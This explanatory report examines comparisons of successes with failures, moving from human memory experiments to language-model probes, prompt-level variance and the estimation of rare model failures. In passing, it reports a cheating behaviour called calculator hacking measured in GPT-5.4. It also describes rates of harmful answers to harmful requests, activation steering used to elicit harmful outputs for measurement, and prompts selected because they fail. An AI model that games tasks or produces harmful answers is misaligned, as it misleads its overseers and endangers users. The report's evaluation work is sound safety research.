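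Because lists were randomly assigned to receive stimulation, the experiment supports a causal conclusion, which no sorted contrast can. But that conclusion is about the electric current, not the activity the classifier detected. Current spreads through connected regions and may improve memory in some other way. The classifier's predicted chance of recall for the next word did rise after stimulation, but only by about one percentage point more than after matched words without it. The classifier may also have learned partly from item effects and serial position.

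The 2018 experiment could not show whether the timing mattered, because every patient's stimulation followed the classifier. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) describes 47 patients who had stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex. For 13 of them, a technical error had scrambled the data used to train the classifier, so stimulation came at effectively random moments. Recall improved in the 34 patients with working classifiers but not in the other 13. The benefit depended on stimulating close to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. The comparison is useful evidence that timing matters, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

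Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, report a similar pattern in 50 patients. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 12.4% on average, while random stimulation made no reliable difference. With closed-loop stimulation, people whose memory was poor without stimulation gained 21.5%, and the rest gained a non-significant 2.8%. Regression to the mean could explain part of this gap if the same unstimulated lists were used both to classify people's memory and to measure their improvement. However, the effect of random stimulation showed no such relationship with baseline memory.

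These three reports are not independent replications, because the teams overlap and 14 patients in the 2023 analysis had also contributed data to the 2018 one. Zhang and colleagues write that memory improvements from brain stimulation have not replicated consistently. In earlier studies, stimulation usually disrupted memory temporarily, especially when it targeted the hippocampus and nearby areas.

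### Waiting for a good moment to learn

Another approach is to change when a person sees each item, rather than intervene directly on the brain. Yoo, Hinds and colleagues (2012), in *When the brain is prepared to learn*, used this approach to study the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds more strongly to scenes than to faces or objects. They first scanned 20 people who studied 250 photographs of scenes. In the two seconds before a scene appeared, activity in the left place area was lower for scenes that people later remembered confidently than for those they forgot.

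In the main experiment, 16 other people lay in the scanner looking at a cross while a computer tracked activity in the place area in real time, relative to a reference region. When activity fell far enough below the reference, which counted as a good state for learning, the computer showed a scene for one second. It also showed a scene when activity rose far enough above the reference, which counted as a bad state. Each person saw between 40 and 80 scenes, at least 24 seconds apart, and took a recognition test about two hours later.

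People recognised 48.8% of the scenes shown during good states and 41.9% of those shown during bad states. They also wrongly claimed to recognise 26.5% of new scenes. Subtracting these false alarms from each person's scores left average accuracies of 22.3% and 15.5%. Twelve of the 16 people did better with scenes shown during good states. The experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether good states helped, bad states hurt, or both.

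Unlike sorting trials afterwards, this design required the researchers to decide what counted as a good state before they knew which scenes people would remember. That left them less freedom to find a difference by accident, which matters because the original difference depended on how they filtered slow drifts from the scanner signal. It was significant with one filter, borderline with another and absent with no filter. An earlier study by Turk-Browne and colleagues had found the opposite relationship, with more activity in the place area before scenes that people later remembered. Yoo and colleagues suggest that differences in the timing of the scenes or in the analysis might explain the reversal, but they did not test this. Their second experiment makes the link between low activity and good memory more credible, although 16 people is a small sample. They also cite experiments in which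 rabbits learned better when researchers timed the training trials to a rhythm in the hippocampus.

Yoo and colleagues describe their method as causal because the measured brain state determined when a scene appeared. But they waited for good states to occur rather than creating them. If people were also more attentive at those moments, attention could have improved their memory while activity in the place area merely accompanied it. The researchers acknowledge that processes elsewhere in the brain may have been responsible. A more direct test would raise or lower activity in the place area on randomly chosen trials and check whether memory changed.

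## What counts as a trial when the subject is a language model?

Halpern and colleagues had to estimate how memorable a word pair was from other people's test results, because a person can study a pair for the first time only once. Nothing carries over from one rollout of a language model to the next, so a researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times and measure directly how often the model fails.

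### Matching the parts of the experiment

The memory experiment has a fairly natural counterpart for models:

| Memory experiment | Language model |
|---|---|
| Participant | One model with fixed weights |
| Item (a word or picture) | Prompt |
| Brain activity during study | Activations on the tokens before the behaviour |
| Later memory test | Scoring of the response |
| Remembered or forgotten | Behaviour present or absent |

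In the car-wash example, the item is the question with its system prompt. The study phase covers that text and any reasoning before the recommendation, and the scored response is "walk" or "drive".

A language-model trial least resembles a memory-experiment trial at the test phase. In a memory experiment, the test takes place minutes or days after the study phase, and the experimenter can change it without changing the recordings made during study. A model's response continues directly from the text on which the researcher records activations, so the researcher has to decide where the period before the behaviour ends.

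The number of participants also differs. A thousand rollouts of Qwen3-8B are like a thousand trials from one person. Researchers can use them to describe that model precisely, but they need experiments on other models to learn whether the result is general.

Researchers can easily mistake two different items for one when they study agents, which use tools over many steps. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish the request a user sees from the full context the model receives, which can include retrieved documents, stored memories and earlier tool results. If a customer-support agent looks up an order whose status has changed since the last run, the model is no longer responding to the same prompt. The steps within a run also share a history and usually a single outcome, so fifty steps of one failed run are not fifty independent failures.

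### Identical prompts give identical activations

A person's brain is in a slightly different state each time a word appears, and some of that variation predicts whether the person will remember the word. In the monkey experiments on choice probability, the neurons' firing varied even though the stimulus was the same on every trial. A model has no equivalent background state, because each rollout starts from the same weights and prompt, and the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Two rollouts of one prompt therefore have the same activations at every layer until they sample different tokens.

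Hydari and Iqbal note that the context, the weights, the sampling settings, the arithmetic and the state of the random-number generator used to pick tokens together fully determine the response. But the generator's state is not part of the activations, so no probe can read it from them.

Rounding can make a model's activations differ slightly between runs on the same text. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models on the same texts with different batch sizes and number formats. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of prompt activations bit-for-bit identical in two of the models. In a common 16-bit format, it typically changed the activations by about 1% or less. Khatri also trained probes to detect spam and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed between runs.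 At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% changed where the two runs had produced different tokens, but only 0.15% changed where the tokens matched.

At temperature zero, two runs may differ only in rounding, so the activations then contain part of the cause. But Khatri found no consistent direction in the rounding noise, which would make it hard for a probe to use. At ordinary temperatures, the random draws matter far more than rounding.

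Activations at the end of the prompt can therefore help to predict how often a prompt fails, but not which of its rollouts will fail. Suppose every prompt fails 10% of the time. A probe may give different prompts different scores, but all prompts are equally likely to fail. The scores then have the same distribution among failures as among successes, so the expected AUC is 0.5, even with a better probe or more data.

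When failure rates do vary, a probe can predict some of the variation. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimated success rates on mathematics problems from 5 or 50 rollouts each, then trained probes to predict those rates from activations at the end of the prompt. Predicted and measured rates had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for a predictor that used only the words in the problem. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest.

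Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. This is plausible, because more of the outcome would then depend on what happens after the prompt. Noisy labels may also contribute to the drop. This model had only five rollouts per problem, which is too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 99% one, and a stronger model has more problems in that range.

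### Splitting the variance

Let y be 1 if a rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let p be the failure rate of its prompt. The split that Wang applies to language models, which separated Model A from Model B, is then:

Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) is the part between prompts and E[p(1 − p)] the part within them. End-of-prompt activations can help to explain only Var(p).

Suppose a researcher samples twenty responses to each of ten prompts. The model fails 90% of the time on the five prompts that contain the word "urgent" and 10% of the time on the other five.

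| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with "urgent" | 90 | 10 |
| Prompts without "urgent" | 10 | 90 |

A feature that responds to "urgent" will be active on the prompt in 90% of failures and 10% of successes, which gives it an AUC of 0.90. No end-of-prompt probe could do better on these prompts, because the feature already ranks them by their true failure rates. But it can't separate failures from successes among rollouts of the prompts that contain the word, where it is active in all 90 failures and all 10 successes, or among rollouts of the other prompts, where it is always inactive.

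The failure rates lie 0.4 above or below their mean of 0.5, so the variance between prompts, Var(p), is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each prompt is p(1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total variance is 0.25, of which 64% is between prompts. If the word causes the failures, the feature is part of a good explanation of that 64%. The remaining 36% needs a different explanation, because it is variation among rollouts that share the same prompt and feature value.

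In practice, the researcher has to estimate p, and estimates from a few rollouts vary by chance. With k rollouts per prompt:

Var(estimated p) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k

With five rollouts per prompt (k = 5), the variance between prompts in this example would appear to be 0.178 instead of 0.16. With one rollout, it would appear to be 0.25, as if all the variation came from the prompts. To correct for this, the researcher can multiply each prompt's estimated p(1 − p) by k/(k − 1), average the results and subtract that average from the total variance.

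### Why a pooled AUC is misleading

Most tests of probes pool rollouts from many prompts and calculate a single AUC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows that this number is a weighted average:

AUC_pooled = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both rollouts come from the same prompt. Any score that depends only on the prompt has an AUC_within of exactly 0.5, because all those pairs are ties. The "urgent" example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, and each of the ten prompts supplies 18 × 2 = 36 of them, so λ is 0.036. The pooled AUC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between prompts, even with twenty rollouts per prompt, and with one rollout per prompt λ is zero.

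Bulut demonstrated the problem on 192,315 public responses to 91,573 mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He scored each response by the fraction of other responses to the same problem that were correct, though most problems had only one other response. The score used neither the response's text nor any activations, yet it predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.873, which is within the range of roughly 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of reasoning models. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues found that other people's test scores predicted recall better than brain scans did.

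Bulut then reconstructed a published experiment in which a probe seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a response. With responses to all problems pooled together, the probe's AUC was 0.849. When he compared responses only with others to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome, its AUC was 0.496. A probe trained on differences within problems did slightly better than chance after 32 tokens, at 0.556. So the original probe had mainly detected which problems were easy.

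Measures of a model's confidence show a milder version of the same pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures based on next-token probabilities in five models. In all twenty combinations, the measure was better at identifying which questions the model usually answered correctly than which of its answers to a given question were correct.

### Three comparisons

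A between-prompt comparison, which suits Model B, compares failures on some prompts with successes on others. The prompts may differ in length, topic, difficulty and other ways, but researchers can narrow the differences by keeping the task the same. Yang and colleagues did this with differently worded requests for the same simple tasks. They found that the components whose output names the task were more active, on average, for wordings that produced correct answers. They then replaced these components' activations on failing prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, which corrected some of the answers. This intervention is better evidence than the difference in activity that the components affect whether the model answers correctly, because the wordings also differed in other ways.

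Matched prompt pairs go further by changing one thing at a time. In the invented example, the researcher could delete "urgent" from the five prompts that contain it and sample them again. If the failure rate falls from 90% to 10%, the word was responsible, but if it stays at 90%, the cause was something else about those prompts. Li and colleagues' change from "couch" to "lamp" works the same way.

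Part of an edit's effect on the failure rate may come simply from rewording the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests, 25 times each. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated a probability of about one in a million that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer. For the most harmful of the question's 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 19%. A typical paraphrase would change the rate less, but a researcher who edits a prompt should also try edits that preserve its meaning, and use enough pairs of original and edited prompts to see whether the edit of interest has a larger effect.

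A matched pair gives clear evidence about failure rates but less clear evidence about activations, because deleting a word changes every activation that represents it, including many unrelated to the failure. The pair also cannot explain why two rollouts of the same prompt end differently.

For that, the researcher needs a within-prompt comparison, which compares failures with successes among rollouts of one prompt and suits Model A. Because the prompt is always the same, it can't be a confound, but the comparison also can't explain why a prompt fails 90% of the time rather than 10%. The comparison also needs prompts that produce both outcomes. In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one coding agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so only about 37% of the tasks would be usable with five rollouts each.

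Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

Once rollouts have diverged, the text itself is a confound. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and tested whether the correct one could be identified from the first 48 tokens, before either had stated a result. Across 237 pairs, a probe on the model's activations chose correctly 71% of the time, while a simple classifier that used only the words in those tokens did so 76% of the time. The probe was also much more accurate when the incorrect answer was the first to state its result (76%) than in the other pairs (52%), so it may have detected how early an answer would state its result more than whether the answer was wrong. A probe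 that does no better than a text-only classifier could still be detecting a real cause, but its accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text.

### A procedure for sorting rollouts

A design that keeps the two sources of variation apart could run as follows.

1. Define the behaviour and write the scoring rule before sampling. Label unfinished responses separately from failures.
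2. Choose prompts that represent the situations of interest, without selecting them for past failures.
3. Sample the same number of rollouts from every prompt under the same settings. Twenty is a reasonable start for a common behaviour. Save the exact text that the model received and produced.
4. Estimate each prompt's failure rate and split the variance, with the correction for the number of rollouts.
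5. Run the model over the saved texts again to record its activations, with one batch size and one number format. Record them at the last token of the prompt and at chosen points after the rollouts diverge but before the behaviour.
6. To study differences between prompts, predict the failure rates from the activations at the last prompt token. Treat each prompt as one data point, and compare the result with a predictor that uses only the text.
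7. To study differences within prompts, predict the outcome of each rollout from the later activations, with a separate intercept for each prompt. Compare this result with a text-only predictor too.
8. Test both predictors on prompts that played no part in fitting them. For the within-prompt predictor, calculate an AUC for each prompt with both outcomes, then average these AUCs.
9. Edit the parts of the prompt that seem to matter, and sample again to see whether the failure rate changes.

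The model in step 7 is:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_i + β·x_ij)))

Here x_ij contains the activations for rollout j of prompt i, β contains their weights, and α_i is the prompt's intercept. The intercept absorbs the effect of whatever is the same in all rollouts of a prompt, much as b_w did for word pairs in Halpern and colleagues' model. In the "urgent" example, the intercepts would account for the whole effect of the word, so its feature would have nothing left to predict. A new prompt has no estimated intercept, but ranking its rollouts doesn't require one, because an intercept can't change their order.

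With few rollouts per prompt, estimating an intercept for every prompt tends to exaggerate β. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing failures with successes within each prompt, without estimating the intercepts. Another option is to subtract each prompt's average activations from those of its rollouts. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. It then tests the direction given by the difference between the average activations of passing and failing attempts. The AUC it reports is for the best single layer, chosen on the same data, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new problems.

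Bulut points out that adjusting for how often a prompt's other rollouts fail reveals each rollout's outcome. If 3 of 10 rollouts fail, each failure has 2 failures among the other nine, while each success has 3. Failures therefore always get a lower count than successes on the same prompt, so the count has an AUC of exactly 0 as a score for failure within a prompt.

### The cost of rare behaviour

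Every step takes more work when failures are rare. To collect 50 cases of a behaviour with a 1% rate, a researcher needs about 50/0.01 = 5,000 rollouts. A smaller sample may contain no cases. With 300 rollouts, the chance of this is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Some misbehaviour is far rarer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT. A form of cheating that the paper calls calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, so collecting 50 cases would take about 142,000 responses.

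A within-prompt comparison is even harder, because it needs many rollouts of the same prompt. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, twenty rollouts of one prompt have only an 18% chance of including a failure. A hundred rollouts would give about one failure and 99 successes, compared with about 50 of each for a prompt that fails half the time.

Running each prompt once with greedy decoding can miss intermittent behaviour almost completely. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. An automated judge scored the responses, and if it wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. But Olmo-3-7B had a flagged response on only 17.9% of requests,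 so the judge's error rate is probably lower than that, unless it varies between models.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Angell and colleagues also estimated these small probabilities with fewer samples, by a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration:

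estimated rate = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here p(x_i) and q(x_i) are the probabilities of response x_i under the original and altered models, and h(x_i) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. In 500 samples from the altered model it appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the response's probability in the original model. Drawing 500 samples from the original model would probably have produced no harmful response. In the experiments, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

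This method works well for measuring a rate but is a less direct way to collect trials for sorting, because the altered model's activations differ from the original's. A researcher could run the original model over the harmful texts, but would have to weight them by the same ratios, and a few texts with large ratios might then dominate the comparison.

Other methods estimate what fraction of a population of prompts triggers a behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches in small models. One searches for inputs that produce a rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. The other fits a distribution to the model's scores for the next token and extrapolates to the rare case. Both outperformed ordinary sampling, and the search worked better than the extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language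 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate in stages how often a model writes an extremely long response. They find the prompts with the longest responses in an initial sample, generate similar prompts whose responses pass the same length threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three thresholds, the estimated probability of passing the last one is 0.1³ = 0.001. The method needed as few as 200 responses. Its prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the researchers say the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate rates in actual use.

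These population methods use greedy decoding, so apart from rounding, a prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does. All the variance is then between prompts, as in Model B.

Jones and colleagues allow for both kinds of variation. From their estimates for individual prompts, they forecast the highest probability likely to appear in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that:

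log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − d × log n

They fit the constants c and d to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have probabilities above 10^−4, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10^−3. A tenfold increase in n has then multiplied the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no probability much above 0.1% would therefore expect the highest among 100,000 to be about 2%.

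In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A forecast from ten prompts is sensitive to which prompts are sampled. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution. It predicts the size of a risk without finding the prompts responsible, so researchers who want to explain the behaviour still have to collect examples.

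### Prompts chosen because they fail

The easiest way to collect failures is to choose or write prompts that cause them. Eshra and colleagues point out that failures collected this way can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search for such prompts can find some that are too unusual to occur in practice and miss others that do occur.

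Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model's release. They had the model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations, and compared the resulting predictions with those from OpenAI's usual set of prompts that had caused failures in the past. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the selected prompts 54%, which is little better than chance.

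Estimates can be poor even when the prompts are representative. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, when the actual rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulated conversations did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

Selected prompts are a problem for trial sorting mainly because the behaviour may have a different cause on those prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, usually because it has misread the question, and in half of the rollouts of prompts that ask it to play a villain. A within-prompt comparison on the villain prompts would take little compute and avoid item effects, and it might correctly find a feature for staying in character. That feature might have nothing to do with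 the ordinary failures. Before applying the result to them, the researcher would have to collect at least a few dozen ordinary failures and check whether the feature distinguishes them from successes on the same prompts.

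## What do comparisons of successes and failures show about task errors?

Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems, are convenient for testing trial sorting on language models because they are common and easy to score. Most of the work so far compares different prompts, so item effects are the main worry, as they were in memory research.

### A feature for the wrong kind of key

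In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a small study with most of the checks one would want. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 300 unfinished sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Tom". A program assembled each sentence at random from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. The model answered by greedy decoding, and an answer was correct only if its first word was the right name. The model completed 239 sentences correctly (79.7%).

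The researchers recorded activations at the eighth of the model's twelve layers as it read the end of each sentence, and used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into 24,576 features. They compared each feature's average on the 61 failures with its average on the 239 successes. The averages differed significantly for 146 features after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Feature 17,491 differed most, averaging 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a gap of 2.93 standard deviations. A public catalogue of GPT-2's features describes it as responding to cryptographic keys. So the word "keys" may activate a representation of encryption that interferes with working out who received the keys.

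But the feature was almost inactive except on the 45 sentences about "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those (93.3%) and on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Any feature that responds to the word "keys" would therefore separate failures from successes, whatever its role in the computation. Predicting failure only from whether a sentence contained "the keys" would give an AUC of (1 + 42/61 − 3/239)/2 = 0.838, almost the same as the feature's 0.839.

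Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution from every position in the 45 sentences and had the model answer again. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

A classifier trained on the model's 768 raw activations predicted failure with an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for a classifier that used the hundred features with the largest differences. The features are easier to interpret than raw activations, but they didn't improve the prediction.

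Both figures are well above 0.838, so the activations contain more information than whether the sentence includes "keys". If the raw classifier ranked every "keys" sentence above all the others, it would need an AUC of about 0.79 on the remaining comparisons to reach 0.929. The additional information could still reflect an item effect, because failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0 to 16.2% and the study has no baseline that uses the words of the sentence. It can't reflect a state effect, because the answers came from greedy decoding.

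As a final check, the researchers repeated the study with five random seeds, each producing a new set of sentences. Between 75.0% and 93.3% of the "keys" sentences failed each time, but feature 17,491 had the largest difference only with the original seed. This is limited evidence against the feature, because the three features that took its place had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with differences of 2.78 to 2.90 standard deviations, so the ranking was close to a tie. Several features evidently respond to the same sentences, so removing one is a limited test, since the others may have the same effect. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge this, and add that the interference might happen before the eighth layer.

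The conclusion about the wording still holds after all these checks. The program chose the object independently of the names, place and sentence pattern, so the comparison amounts to a randomised experiment and shows that the phrase "the keys" causes failures. It doesn't show why, but the model may sometimes have continued with "the", as in "the keys to the car", which the scoring rule would count as a failure.

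The study does not support the idea that the cryptographic feature causes the failures, and it explains little about the model's other mistakes. When the researchers left out the "keys" sentences, the number of features that differed significantly fell from 146 to 5, although they could have missed some because only 19 failures remained.

### Signs of failure that are common in successes

Looking only at the failures can also mislead. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examines what happens when a prompt forbids the obvious answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 2,500 prompts, each calling for a single word. Under greedy decoding, it used the forbidden word on 624 of them, or 25%.

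A popular explanation is priming, the idea that naming a word makes the model more likely to produce it. Rana tested two possible signs of this. The first is more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". Attention here means the weights that determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The second sign is that the instruction raises the word's probability when it should lower it.

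| Sign | Share of failures | Share of successes | Failure rate when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word | 89.6% | 92.6% | 24% |
| Instruction raises the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the numbers of failures and successes. The attention sign is slightly more common in successes than in failures, so a prompt that shows it is no more likely to fail than the average prompt. The fact that nine in ten failures show the sign therefore doesn't strongly support priming. An earlier version of the paper sorted failures into types without checking how often the signs appeared in successes.

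The probability sign is associated with failure, partly by definition. A prompt counts as a failure when the forbidden word is the model's top choice despite the instruction, and anything that raises the word's probability makes that more likely. The sign therefore describes what happened in about a quarter of the failures but doesn't explain why the instruction backfired on those prompts.

Rana also measured how hard each prompt was, using the probability of the forbidden word when the instruction was absent. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of sampled answers when this baseline probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. This baseline probability averaged 0.80 for failures and 0.39 for successes, so comparing the two groups directly would mostly have compared hard prompts with easy ones. Rana therefore compared prompts of similar difficulty.

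Among the hardest prompts, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Among the easiest, it lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures. Rana acknowledges that the definition of failure guarantees part of this gap.

The activations show something that doesn't follow from the definition, which is that the failures don't simply come from prompts with a stronger pull towards the forbidden word. Rana estimated how probable that word would be if the model had to answer from each layer in turn. Without the instruction, the estimates for the hardest prompts were almost the same whether or not the prompts later failed, ending at 0.94 for failures and 0.93 for successes. With the instruction, the two groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. So the instruction has less effect on the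 prompts that fail.

It is still unclear why the instruction works on some prompts but not on others that are equally hard. The prompts included idioms, facts and invented scenes, and these differences remain after matching for difficulty. Rana sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, but comparing them can't help much here. Each answer is a single word, so all sixteen share the same activations until the model starts to write its answer.

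### Are the right components too weak?

Yang and colleagues argue that some wordings of a request fail in Llama because they activate certain attention heads too weakly. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. To find the relevant ones, the team translated each head's output into the words it most favoured and looked for words that describe the task, such as "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. On average, 73% of the heads they found with written instructions also appeared when the prompt gave only examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

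Besides the heads' greater activity on successful prompts, there is evidence from adding examples to a prompt. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the heads' activity as examples were added. But extra examples probably change many other things inside the model, and anything that grows with their number would show the same correlation.

Scaling up the heads' activity corrected some of the failed prompts and led more of the heads that retrieve answers to produce the right answer. In a related experiment, activations taken from a different task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect, so the scaled heads seem to carry information about the particular task. They account for about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

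This still doesn't show that weak heads caused the original failures, because a strong signal about the task might make up for a problem elsewhere. In another of the paper's experiments, strengthening the heads for "Python" made the model write Python when the prompt called for JavaScript, so a large enough boost can override the prompt. The most informative intervention would raise the heads only to their usual level on successful prompts, but the repairs that Yang and colleagues emphasise come from raising them further.

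Comparisons of successes and failures suggest that some failures happen because a prompt also activates a competing task. In one case, the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, after the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea". The second example could pair the missile with either its maker or its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with the Hwasong-6 example activated the heads for companies less and the heads for countries more.

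In a second test of this idea, the model had to choose a number from a short list. It was right 94% of the time when the examples clearly called for "the even number", but 0% of the time when they also fitted "the first number". This result supports the account of competing tasks, though it is odd to call the answers errors, since choosing the first number is a reasonable response to those examples.

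### Predicting errors before the answer

Other researchers train probes to predict mistakes without trying to identify a cause. A natural baseline for these probes uses only the prompt's difficulty. If difficulty is defined as the model's own failure rate on that prompt, a probe that reads only the prompt cannot outperform the baseline. Such a probe can still be useful if it estimates the failure rate better than the prompt's wording or a human difficulty rating does.

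In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with a baseline that used only the text. They asked six models trivia questions at temperature zero and recorded the activations at the end of each question. To get the probe's direction, they subtracted the average activations for wrongly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones, as memory researchers do with brain recordings. The baseline was a classifier trained on numerical summaries of the questions, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The researchers also asked each model how confident it was.

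They trained the probe and the text baseline on trivia, then tested them on new trivia questions and five other sets. The table gives the average AUC over the six models.

| Test questions | Text baseline | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
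| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text baseline did better than the probe in five of the six models, so the probe's AUC of 0.78 is no evidence that activations predict errors better than the question's wording does. The probe did better on new kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text baseline had learned clues specific to trivia, while the probe had learned a more general signal of whether the model would be right.

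That is a reasonable reading, but the signal could instead reflect how familiar the subject is. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. A measure of how often a name appears in ordinary text might do nearly as well, and none of the baselines tests this directly. The text baseline also had little chance on arithmetic because it was trained on trivia questions, which contain almost no information about which sums are hard. Training it on some questions of each new kind would have made the comparison fairer.

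Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether probes could predict how hard problems are for people. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school competition. Each had a difficulty score calculated from students' results with an item-response model, the kind that Halpern and colleagues used for word pairs. The probes predicted these human scores, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rates. But difficulty for people differs from difficulty for the model. As OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more of the problems that people find hard, and human difficulty became less closely related to the difficulty that the probes predicted for the model.

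At all three reasoning settings, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its errors better than the human scores did. On three other maths benchmarks, the researchers predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. The probe's average AUC was 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.64 at the highest, compared with 0.68 and 0.58 for a classifier that used only the words. For greedy answers from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length alone gave an AUC of 0.73, higher than the probe's 0.68.

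These results are fairly good evidence that activations contain information about difficulty that simpler text measures and human ratings miss. A tougher baseline would be other models' results on the same question, much as Halpern and colleagues used other people's test results. Both probe studies ran several models on the same questions, so their data would already allow this comparison.

### Predicting errors during the answer

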